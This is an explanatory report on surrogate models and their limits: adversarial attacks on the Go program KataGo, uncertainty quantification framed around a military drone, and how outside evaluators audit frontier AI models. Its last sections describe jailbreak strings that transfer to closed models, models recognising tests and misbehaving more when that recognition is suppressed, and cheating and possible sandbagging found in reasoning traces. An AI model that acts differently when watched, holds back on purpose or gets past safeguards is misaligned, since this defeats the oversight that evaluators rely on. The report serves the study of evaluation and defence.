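| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Some defences did make attacks harder, but none kept out every new attacker. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits and only 4 per cent at 4,096.

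Each version of KataGo in the nine rounds learned to beat the attackers it had met, usually more than 95 per cent of the time, but remained vulnerable to a ring of another size or with different stones inside. A human player would easily see that these are the same trick. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits.

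The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because changing the network didn't remove it. That is plausible, though they didn't train a strong program by another method to compare.

More recent work has reduced the problem but not solved it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers with ordinary ones. In games that began from ring positions, their program lost to the original attacker 24 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a program without those layers. They leave other attackers to future research, and earlier defences also did well against the original attacker. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says that it now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but calls the underlying problem "still unsolved".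 AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since moved to a transformer design and misreads complicated fights less often. That report concerns ordinary games, however, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to a new attacker.

### Choosing between two tactics

The same mistake can happen when people choose a tactic and no machine is learning. Suppose the army has two tactics for getting a truck past the drone. In tactic A, the driver swerves right after the first missed dive. In tactic B, the driver heads for the nearest trees.

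| | Against the surrogate | Against the real drone, if the surrogate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic A | 90% | 40% |
| Tactic B | 70% | 65% |

If the army tests only on the surrogate, it will choose A. Let $p$ be the chance that the surrogate is right about how the drone turns. Then A is better when

$$0.9p + 0.4(1-p) \;>\; 0.7p + 0.65(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $0.45p > 0.25$, or $p$ above about 0.56. At $p = 0.8$, A succeeds 80 per cent of the time and B 69 per cent. At $p = 0.5$, the figures are 65 and 67.5 per cent.

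Choosing A over B gains 20 percentage points if the surrogate is right and loses 25 if it is wrong. A is therefore better on average only if $p$, the probability that the surrogate is right, exceeds $25/(20+25)$. A commander who wanted the best worst-case result would choose B whatever $p$ was.

The army doesn't know $p$, but it can ask what would have to be true for A to be the right choice, and whether it has evidence for that. It should be especially doubtful if engineers chose A by trying a thousand tactics on one surrogate, because the winner of such a search is more likely than a typical tactic to depend on a quirk of that surrogate. Drivers were probably heading for trees before anyone built a surrogate, so B's record depends less on that search.

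### Training against many opponents

One remedy is to train against a population of opponents. Lanctot and colleagues propose a method called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which works as follows:

1. Start with one simple policy for each player, such as acting at random.
2. Play every combination of the policies so far and record the scores.
3. Use the scores to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
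4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, add it to the population, and go back to step 2.

A player that relies on an opponent always turning left will do badly once the mixture of opponents includes one that turns right. In laser tag, a faster approximation of PSRO with ten levels of policies reduced the average loss with unfamiliar players from 34 to 6 per cent on the smallest map and from 72 to 15 per cent on the largest. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss fell to 25 per cent with three levels and 16 per cent with five.

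The main drawback of the population method is the computing it requires. With $K$ policies for each of $n$ players, the full method needs scores for $K^n$ combinations, which is 100 for two players with ten policies each and 10,000 for four players. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics. Players can lose some skill with familiar partners. In the game of finding a destination, pairs that trained together scored 90.2 with the population method and 108.7 without it, although on the middle laser-tag map such pairs scored higher with it.

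A population of surrogates also helps only if at least one of them resembles the original, and five surrogates with similar training may all differ from it. Suppose three of the five turn left after a missed dive. Averaged over all five, tactic A succeeds 70 per cent of the time and tactic B 68 per cent, so A is still slightly better. But this calculation uses three in five as the probability that the enemy's drone turns left, when it is only the share of the army's own training runs that produced a surrogate that does.

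### Training an attacker against oneself

The army can also hold its truck's software fixed and train a simulated drone to beat it, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. The drone's learned strategy approximates a best response, which is the strategy that does the most damage to one particular player. This method requires no knowledge of how the enemy thinks, and the army has full access to its own software. It does require an accurate model of what the enemy's drone can physically do, as does building a strong wargame opponent.

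Ordinary matches are a poor substitute for testing a system against an opponent trained to beat it. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents for a digital card game that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced a program trained to beat it. The study trained only one attacker per agent, so the exact gap is uncertain. Varying the situation instead of the opponent can also reveal weak spots. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) did this with TiZero, a strong football-playing program, and found many situations in which weaker programs did better.

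Finding weaknesses takes much more computing than fixing them. In the nine-round Go experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. Fixes can also have side effects. The rule against early passing made KataGo play on in games that were already decided, which annoys human opponents.

Even the two remedies together may leave a system easy to beat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. Population methods, including PSRO, generally produced fighters that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But every fighter eventually lost more than half its games to an attacker trained against it, and people could beat the fighters fairly consistently by defending and throwing well-timed low kicks.

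### How quickly a surrogate goes out of date

KataGo's developers changed its training soon after they learned about the attack, and within about five months the original attacker no longer worked. An enemy who notices that trucks have begun to swerve right will probably react too. The surrogate may have been accurate when the army built it, then become inaccurate because the army acted on what it learned.

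The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how quickly opponents adapt. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how Ukraine had spent that time learning to stop Russian attack drones, increasingly with cheap interceptors, when Russia introduced faster, jet-powered ones. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of the jet-powered drones got through at the beginning of summer 2026. A few months later, the Ukrainian General Staff reported shooting down 77.4 per cent of them, so the share getting through had roughly halved. These are one side's figures, but they fit the Ukrainian military's assessment, in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, that battlefield technology changes every few months.

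A drone that flew twice as fast as a Shahed-136 would halve a radar crew's warning time, so practice against a propeller-driven copy would no longer be enough. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia has kept using conventional drones alongside jet-powered ones, so the crew would need both the old surrogate and a faster one.

Ageing can also reverse the choice between the two tactics. Suppose the army is 90 per cent sure of its surrogate on the day it finishes, and each month there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy changes how the drone turns. After $t$ months, the chance that the surrogate is still right is

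$$p = 0.9 \times 0.9^{t}$$

This is 0.59 after four months and 0.53 after five, so in the fifth month B becomes the better choice. The monthly figure is a guess, and it would probably rise once drivers started using A. If a team needs four months to validate the surrogate, the army will have about a month to benefit from it.

Enemy engineers can change a drone's recogniser faster than its engine, and the change is harder to detect. Spotters can hear a jet engine and specialists can examine its wreckage, but a drone with new weights looks the same. The army could watch for changes by leaving a few unpainted decoys beside the road. If drones used to dive on nine in ten decoys and now dive on only six out of ten, the recogniser may have changed. With similar weather and light, and independent dives, an unchanged recogniser would produce a count of six or fewer only about one time in eighty.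 The decoys would not reveal a change that affected only ambulances.

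## How can a tester say how wrong a surrogate may be?

Decoys beside the road can warn the army that the drone has changed, but they don't show how far to trust the surrogate. With only one surrogate, nobody can tell which parts of its behaviour come from evidence and which from the engineers' guesses. If the army builds twenty, each with different guesses, it can see where they disagree and check their predictions against the drone. It can then quantify most of its uncertainty, although part of the estimate will be a judgement.

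### Twenty guesses instead of one

The engineers start by listing the training choices they don't know and giving each one a range. For example, up to a third of the enemy's training photographs might show snow, the architecture might be any of five that fit on a small chip, and the loss function might penalize a missed tank up to ten times as heavily as a wasted dive. The list should also include sources of randomness. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) counts even different versions of the same software library as one.

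The engineers then pick a value for each choice at random, train a recogniser, and repeat. Suppose they train sixty recognisers, run them through the scenes in the forty films, and keep the twenty that dive and pass in nearly the same places as the drone. Statisticians call this history matching. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) describes it as finding every setting of a model that comes acceptably close to past observations, given all the relevant uncertainties. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because the films and radar tracks contain errors.

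All twenty surrogates fit the old films, so the army needs new films to tell the surrogates apart. It should write down each surrogate's prediction before a new film arrives, because engineers who have seen the film may adjust the surrogates to fit it. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of modelling and testing, ideally starting before any live data exist. *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* (Werner, 2023) calls this loop "predict, live test, refine".

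If seventeen of the twenty surrogates dive on a truck under a net, the army might predict with 85 per cent confidence that the drone will dive. One film of the drone can't show whether 85 per cent was right. But if the army makes twenty such predictions and the drone dives only ten times, the family of surrogates is missing something about how the drone behaves.

### Comparing live and simulated results

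Testers also need a better way to compare a surrogate with the original than judging by eye whether the two sets of results are close enough. *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data* (Metts and Miller, 2023) describes a statistical test from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which supports the Pentagon's test office, and applies it to American torpedoes, comparing shots in the water with simulated shots.

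They fitted one formula to the live shots and another to the simulated ones. Each formula estimates the chance of a hit from conditions such as depth, and has a coefficient for the effect of each condition. The test asks whether the two sets of coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. For a single number $b$, estimated once from each source, the calculation is

$$W = \frac{(b_{\text{sim}} - b_{\text{live}})^2}{s_{\text{sim}}^2 + s_{\text{live}}^2}$$

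where each $s$ is a standard error, the typical error of that estimate. With several coefficients, the test does the same thing using matrices.

If the drone in the films starts its dive 900 metres from the truck on average, with a standard error of 60 metres, and the surrogate starts at 1,000 metres, with a standard error of 10, then $W = 100^2/(10^2 + 60^2)$, or 2.7. If the true averages were equal, $W$ would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so 2.7 isn't strong evidence of a difference. A million more simulated dives would cut the surrogate's standard error almost to zero but raise $W$ only to 2.8. Enough new films to cut the standard error for the filmed dives to 30 metres would raise $W$ to 10, if the gap stayed at 100 metres.

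A result below the threshold doesn't show that the surrogate is right, because a test can easily miss a difference in a small sample. Metts and Miller checked this using artificial data with a small built-in difference. Their main test detected it only about 10 per cent of the time with 60 live and 90 simulated runs, but 98 per cent of the time with 400 and 600. A variant detected the difference 43 per cent of the time in the smaller samples, but it raised a false alarm in about a third of cases when live results were much more scattered than simulated ones.

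The army has forty films, but some testers have had far less data. *Value of Statistical Thinking in DOD T and E* (2016) asks how testers could validate a missile-defence simulation with four live events. The simulation could repeat an event hundreds of times, according to IDA (2015). The 2016 presentation suggests comparing intermediate measurements, such as the distance at which the radar first detects a missile. The army could likewise record when the drone first turns towards a truck and how long it circles, which would give it more to compare than just whether the drone dived or passed.

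No statistical test can make up for conditions missing from the live data. A tester with forty films shot in summer can't use them to say how wrong the surrogate may be in snow. Similarly, the torpedo simulation covered two versions of the torpedo's software, but the live shots used only one. Metts and Miller's test can adjust for the mismatch, but they warn that a good result would at best justify accrediting the simulation for the version used in the live shots.

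### A term for the model's own error

Sometimes a model is wrong in a way that no choice of settings can fix. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dealt with this by giving the model's error a term of its own, now usually called model discrepancy:

$$z = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is what an observer measures under conditions $x$, $\eta$ is the model's output with settings $\theta$, $\delta$ is the discrepancy, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement error. The method estimates $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Its predictions account for uncertainty in the settings and are meant to correct any errors the data reveal.

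*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) shows what happens without the extra term. A machine turns effort into work, and the model sets work equal to effort times a constant. The true constant is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as effort rises, so the real relationship is curved. O'Hagan fitted the straight-line model to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4.

| Measurements | Estimate of the constant | Standard error |
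|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

More data made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.65.

When O'Hagan added a discrepancy term to the model, predictions within the measured range were good and improved with more data. More data from that range didn't improve predictions outside it. For any value of the model's constant, some discrepancy exactly makes up the difference between the model's output and the measurements, so the measurements alone can't show how much of the result to attribute to the model and how much to the discrepancy.

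Modellers can do better if they know something about the discrepancy beforehand, for example that friction causes no loss at zero effort and more loss as effort rises. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) accurately predicted how mirrors for chip-making equipment behave at temperatures far above those in their data. Their method needs an assumption about the average discrepancy over parts of the range, and it is meant for settings with a physical meaning. Well-known physics also helps the United States assess its nuclear stockpile, which Werner notes it has done without underground explosions since the 1990s.

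The army has no such knowledge of the recogniser. It can't even say whether snow would make the surrogate dive more often or less often than the original.

The army can still separate the errors it can explore from those it can't. Goldstein and colleagues call discrepancy internal if modellers can assess it by changing their model and rerunning it, and external if no experiment on the model can measure it. The army can estimate the internal part from how much the twenty surrogates disagree. The external part includes anything the enemy did that isn't on the engineers' list, and anything on the list that the engineers had no time to vary.

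### What 20,000 successes are worth

Now the camouflage designers bring a new paint pattern. Each of the twenty surrogates makes 1,000 attacks on a truck painted in this pattern, in varying light and from varying angles, and every attack fails.

If a countermeasure fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

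$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With $n = 20{,}000$, the bound is 0.015 per cent, or about one failure in 6,700 attacks. But the trials aren't independent, because all 1,000 attacks by one surrogate use the same weights. If the pattern fools that surrogate once, it will probably fool it again. The army wants to know whether the pattern will work on a new recogniser, and it has tried only twenty, so $n$ should be 20. The bound is then 14 per cent, more than 900 times as high.

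Even 14 per cent could be too low. If the engineers trained five surrogates on each of only four collections of photographs, and the photographs largely determine whether the pattern works, then $n$ is closer to four. With $n = 4$, the bound would be 53 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the original resembles a random draw from the family. The enemy may have done something that none of the twenty reflects, such as training on pictures of painted trucks. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the original lies outside the family, and the pattern fails whenever it does, the figure becomes

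$$0.8 \times 0.14 + 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.31$$

The 20 per cent in this last step is an expert's judgement, not a result from film or simulated attacks, and another expert might choose a very different number. mogp-emulator's *Expert Assessment of Model Discrepancy*, a guide for modellers, likewise uses an expert's beliefs when there are too few observations to measure a model's error. The army should therefore report the judgement separately and show how much the result depends on it.

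| Judged chance that the original lies outside the family | Resulting figure for failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 48% |

More trials on the same surrogates would not change these figures, because repetition doesn't reduce what the Department of Defense calls knowledge uncertainty, such as that caused by limited intelligence about a foreign weapon. Training more surrogates would help up to a point. Success on each of about 300 surrogates would lower the 14 per cent to 1 per cent, but the 31 per cent would fall only to 21 per cent, because there would still be a 20 per cent chance that the original lies outside the family.

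### One look at the original

A single painted decoy could tell the army more than another million simulated attacks. Suppose the drones dive on nine in ten unpainted decoys, and one passes over the painted decoy. This was certain to happen if the pattern always works, and had a 10 per cent chance if the pattern does nothing. Taking 31 per cent as the starting chance of failure, the new chance is

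$$\frac{0.31 \times 0.1}{0.31 \times 0.1 + 0.69 \times 1} \approx 0.04$$

If the drone dives instead, the army learns that the pattern is unreliable before painting any real trucks. Either result applies mainly to the test conditions, so a decoy's survival on a summer afternoon is weak evidence that the same pattern would work in snow.

When the army can arrange only a few observations, it should choose scenes on which the surrogates disagree. If ten of the twenty dive on a truck at dusk and ten pass, one clear film of that scene is evidence against half of them. Another film of a plain truck at noon will probably teach the army nothing if all twenty dive on it. The Department of Defense similarly recommends more live tests where a change in conditions strongly affects a model's output.

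### Averages and worst cases

The 14 per cent figure comes from treating the enemy's training choices as random draws, which some analysts would reject. The Department of Defense usually represents knowledge uncertainty as a range without probabilities. It recommends nested sampling, in which an outer loop picks values for the unknown quantities and an inner loop repeats the simulation to capture random variation. This gives a range of possible answers, such as "the pattern hides between 10 and 95 per cent of trucks".

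A band can lead to a different decision from an average, as with the truck driver's two tactics. Suppose pattern A hides 95 per cent of trucks from each of nineteen surrogates but only 10 per cent from the twentieth, while pattern B hides 80 per cent from each of the twenty. A tester comparing averages would choose A, which hides 91 per cent, but one comparing worst cases would choose B.

Averaging makes sense if the army can try A on a few trucks and stop when it fails. If it has to paint the whole fleet first, the worst case matters more, because the trucks would tend to fail together. With a 31 per cent chance of failure, there may be nearly one chance in three that all the trucks lose their protection, rather than about a third of them losing it. Worst-case analysis is also better when nobody can defend the probabilities, or when one failure would be disastrous.

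This approach also has a weakness. One can always imagine a recogniser that works against every pattern, which would make any paint a waste of money. The army therefore still has to decide which recognisers are realistic enough to count. It could also paint half the fleet with each pattern, to limit the damage if one pattern failed.

### A family from one imagination

The most serious objection to this is that the tester chose the family of surrogates. If no engineer thinks of a heat-sensing camera, none of the twenty surrogates will have one, and they may all agree for that reason alone.

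Climate scientists often judge their uncertainty by comparing models from different research groups, and they have argued about this method for years. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) points out that the groups share ideas, data and even sections of code, so their models may share biases. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) acknowledged that such collections can't span every possible model. *Multi model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) discusses the criticism that these collections are "ensembles of opportunity", made up of whatever models exist at the time. Even two unrelated models can agree because both rest on the same false assumption, as the climate-science blog RealClimate notes.

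The army can at least design its family deliberately. It can give a second team different photographs, withhold the first team's list, and ask both teams to include designs they consider unlikely. This should widen the range, but the second team may not think of the heat-sensing camera either.

Disagreement among surrogates is informative even when agreement isn't. If twenty surrogates from one narrow group of engineers already disagree about the ambulance, adding more unusual surrogates can't narrow the range of answers, so the army knows not to rely on any prediction in that case.

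Where the surrogates agree, the army can test whether the agreement means anything by predicting new kinds of scene. Suppose all twenty make the same prediction for a net, for dusk and for rain, and the drone matches all three. If an original from outside the family would match each one only half the time, and one from inside it always would, the chance that the original lies outside drops from 20 per cent to

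$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5^3}{0.2 \times 0.5^3 + 0.8} \approx 0.03$$

and the figure for the paint pattern drops from 31 to about 17 per cent. The "half the time" is another guess, and a drone that behaves like the family in rain may still behave differently in snow. A clear miss would be useful in another way. If all twenty surrogates dived on a truck under a net and the drone flew past, the engineers would know that their list probably lacked something, and that they should start looking for it in how the drone handles nets.

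## What can outsiders establish about a frontier model they cannot open?

Most outside evaluators of frontier AI models can query the models themselves, so they need a surrogate much less often than the army does. But a model's answers don't show why it gave them, whether it would behave the same way outside a test, or whether other people are using the same model.

### What each level of access allows

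When a model refuses an evaluator's request for help with making a biological weapon, it may not know how to help, it may know but have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access doesn't let an auditor study such filters apart from the rest of the system. The reason for the refusal matters because a model that knows the answer becomes dangerous as soon as somebody finds a way around the refusal.

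Testing a version without safeguards would settle most of this. If that version can't give a useful answer either, the model probably lacks the knowledge, unless it is holding back on purpose. Evaluators can look for signs of that in the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" then made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

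| Access | What an evaluator can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What users can get the model and its filters to do | Whether a refusal comes from the model or a filter |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Whether it is holding back, and how well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Signs of cheating, holding back or suspecting a test | Reasons that the model doesn't write down |
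| Weights | Attacks guided by gradients, abilities that retraining brings out, internal activity | What the model learned from, and how the company runs it |
| Training records | Whether test questions were in the training data, and what training rewarded | How the model behaves, unless the evaluator can also run it |

Casper and colleagues argue that the first row isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and this approach has missed jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

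*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the actual system, auditors can easily repeat their queries, and the same method works whatever the system's internal design. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. But the paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee would hold only if the company served everyone the model that the auditor tested, and the model behaved in use as it does in tests.

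Evaluators' access improved during 2026, but unevenly. Early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In its June 2026 progress report, METR says the depth of access let it state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

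In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas the Pentagon wants its contracts to include access to suppliers' weights and training data.

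### Testing DeepSeek from its weights

Some foreign developers publish their models' weights, so a government can test these models without having to capture them. Such testing is the closest civilian equivalent of foreign materiel exploitation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this work.

CAISI published its first evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. MeriTalk reported that three DeepSeek models fell behind four American ones "across almost every benchmark". According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

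In April 2026, CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on rented cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. The American models in the comparison are closed, so CAISI presumably used them through their makers' interfaces.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
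| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Translating programs (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

(CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the challenges.)

CAISI combined all its tests into one scale by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a task has difficulty $\delta$, the chance of success is

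$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

On the published version of the scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

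CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, while a developer can choose which scores to publish. Questions that were never public are also less likely to have ended up in the training data. But the eight months are an average over very different gaps. DeepSeek was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 in hacking and 3 points behind in mathematics, where both scored near the top of the scale, so the test could hardly have shown a bigger difference.

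CAISI isn't a neutral party either. The Commerce Secretary introduced its 2025 report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the public tests, which is good protection against bias, but outsiders can't repeat PortBench until CAISI releases it.

DeepSeek V4's weights, like those of a captured recogniser, don't reveal the training data or every behaviour that a rare input might trigger. They also don't show how DeepSeek's own app behaves, since the company can add filters and instructions or run a different version. A published model also may not be its maker's best. Arms exporters have long sold weaker versions of the weapons they keep, and an AI developer could do the same.

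### Open-weight stand-ins for closed models

Some tests require model weights that an outside evaluator doesn't have. The evaluator can instead run those tests on an open-weight model and check whether the results carry over to the closed one.

In the best-known case, published in 2023, Zou and colleagues used the gradients of open models, including Vicuna, to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models comply with harmful requests. When they pasted the same strings into closed models, the attack worked on GPT-3.5 more than 80 per cent of the time and on Claude 2 about 2 per cent of the time. Vicuna's makers had trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may be why it was a better surrogate for OpenAI's models than for Claude 2.

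An evaluator who had tested the strings only on Vicuna would have been roughly right about GPT-3.5 but badly wrong about Claude 2. Testing them on the closed models required only ordinary black-box access, so Vicuna was useful for finding attacks even though it was a poor guide to which models they would work on.

Similar test scores are only limited evidence that one model can stand in for another. In CAISI's 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 and the closed GPT-5.4 mini scored within 7 percentage points of each other on all eight tests for which both had scores. Each solved 32 per cent of the hacking challenges, but not necessarily the same ones, so an evaluator would need to compare their results challenge by challenge before using one in place of the other. Kim and colleagues found that capable models often give the same wrong answers, which suggests some overlap, but their evidence comes from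 exam questions, not hacking.

Substituting an open model for a closed one is most justified when researchers are studying a method. For example, they can test whether retraining an open model brings out an ability it normally hides, and measure how well the retraining works. The result is much weaker evidence about which abilities a particular closed model is hiding. An open model that is eight months behind closed models is also unlikely to show something that appeared in them last month.

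### Testing one model while the public uses another

A company can change a model after evaluators have tested it, and it need not tell anyone. It might quantise the weights (round them to save memory), fine-tune the model, or watermark the text the model generates.

Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detecting such changes as a statistical problem. A tester sends the same questions to a trusted copy and to the service, then measures how alike the answers are. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ two from the service, and $k$ a score for how closely two answers match, such as the number of positions at which they have the same character. The difference between the two sources is

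$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many answers. It is zero if the sources are identical, because answers from different sources then match each other as well as answers from the same source do.

For a simple case, let $k$ be 1 when two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time and the service 60 per cent, and both answer "no" the rest of the time, the difference is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. The tester then has to check whether chance could produce a difference of that size.

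The method detected a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time, using an average of ten answers per question. Gao and colleagues applied it in the summer of 2024 to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. It covered three providers and eight model configurations. On mathematics and science questions, the test distinguished one provider's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini from the official models. A separate method, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers, also suggested a mismatch, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers who bought access from such a provider could have published results about the wrong model.

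A pass is less informative, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating one as proof that the provider serves the right model. If a service behaved differently on one question in a million, a tester who sent 10,000 random questions would have about a 1 per cent chance of asking such a question.

Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model. An evaluator can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service, or this month's official answers with last month's. The evaluator needs the company's help to compare the official service with the version the company tested before release.

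Outsiders can also test the right model and miss that its safeguards are off elsewhere. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An evaluator testing the public service during those months could have found the filters working. The public learned about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it.

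### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

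A model that can spot a test when asked about it may not suspect one unprompted, or act on the suspicion. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has evidence on both. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. They needed the model's weights for that experiment. An outsider with a public interface could at most have counted the remarks, which would miss any suspicion the model didn't mention.

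The effect on test results could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability $m$ when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share $r$ of tests and a share $f$ of real uses, then

$$\frac{\text{rate in real use}}{\text{rate in tests}} = \frac{(1-f)\,m}{(1-r)\,m} = \frac{1-f}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, misbehaviour is 4.5 times as common in real use as in the tests. If evaluators can make their tests realistic enough that $r$ falls to $f$, the two rates become equal, even if the model is still sometimes suspicious.

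By 2026, evaluators were limiting their conclusions because models could recognise tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for deception, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs so often referred to being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the same model, METR disagreed with the company mainly about test recognition, because it may weaken the alignment assessment that Anthropic relied on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe".

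### What METR saw and the public did not

In that August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from very low in February. One of the models it covered was "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Outsiders can't query it, so they can rely only on the company's account and whatever an evaluator with more access can add.

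Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

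The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader of the public version who was just as careful would have formed too favourable a view and had no way to discover the error.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they checked Anthropic's account of its models rather than the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

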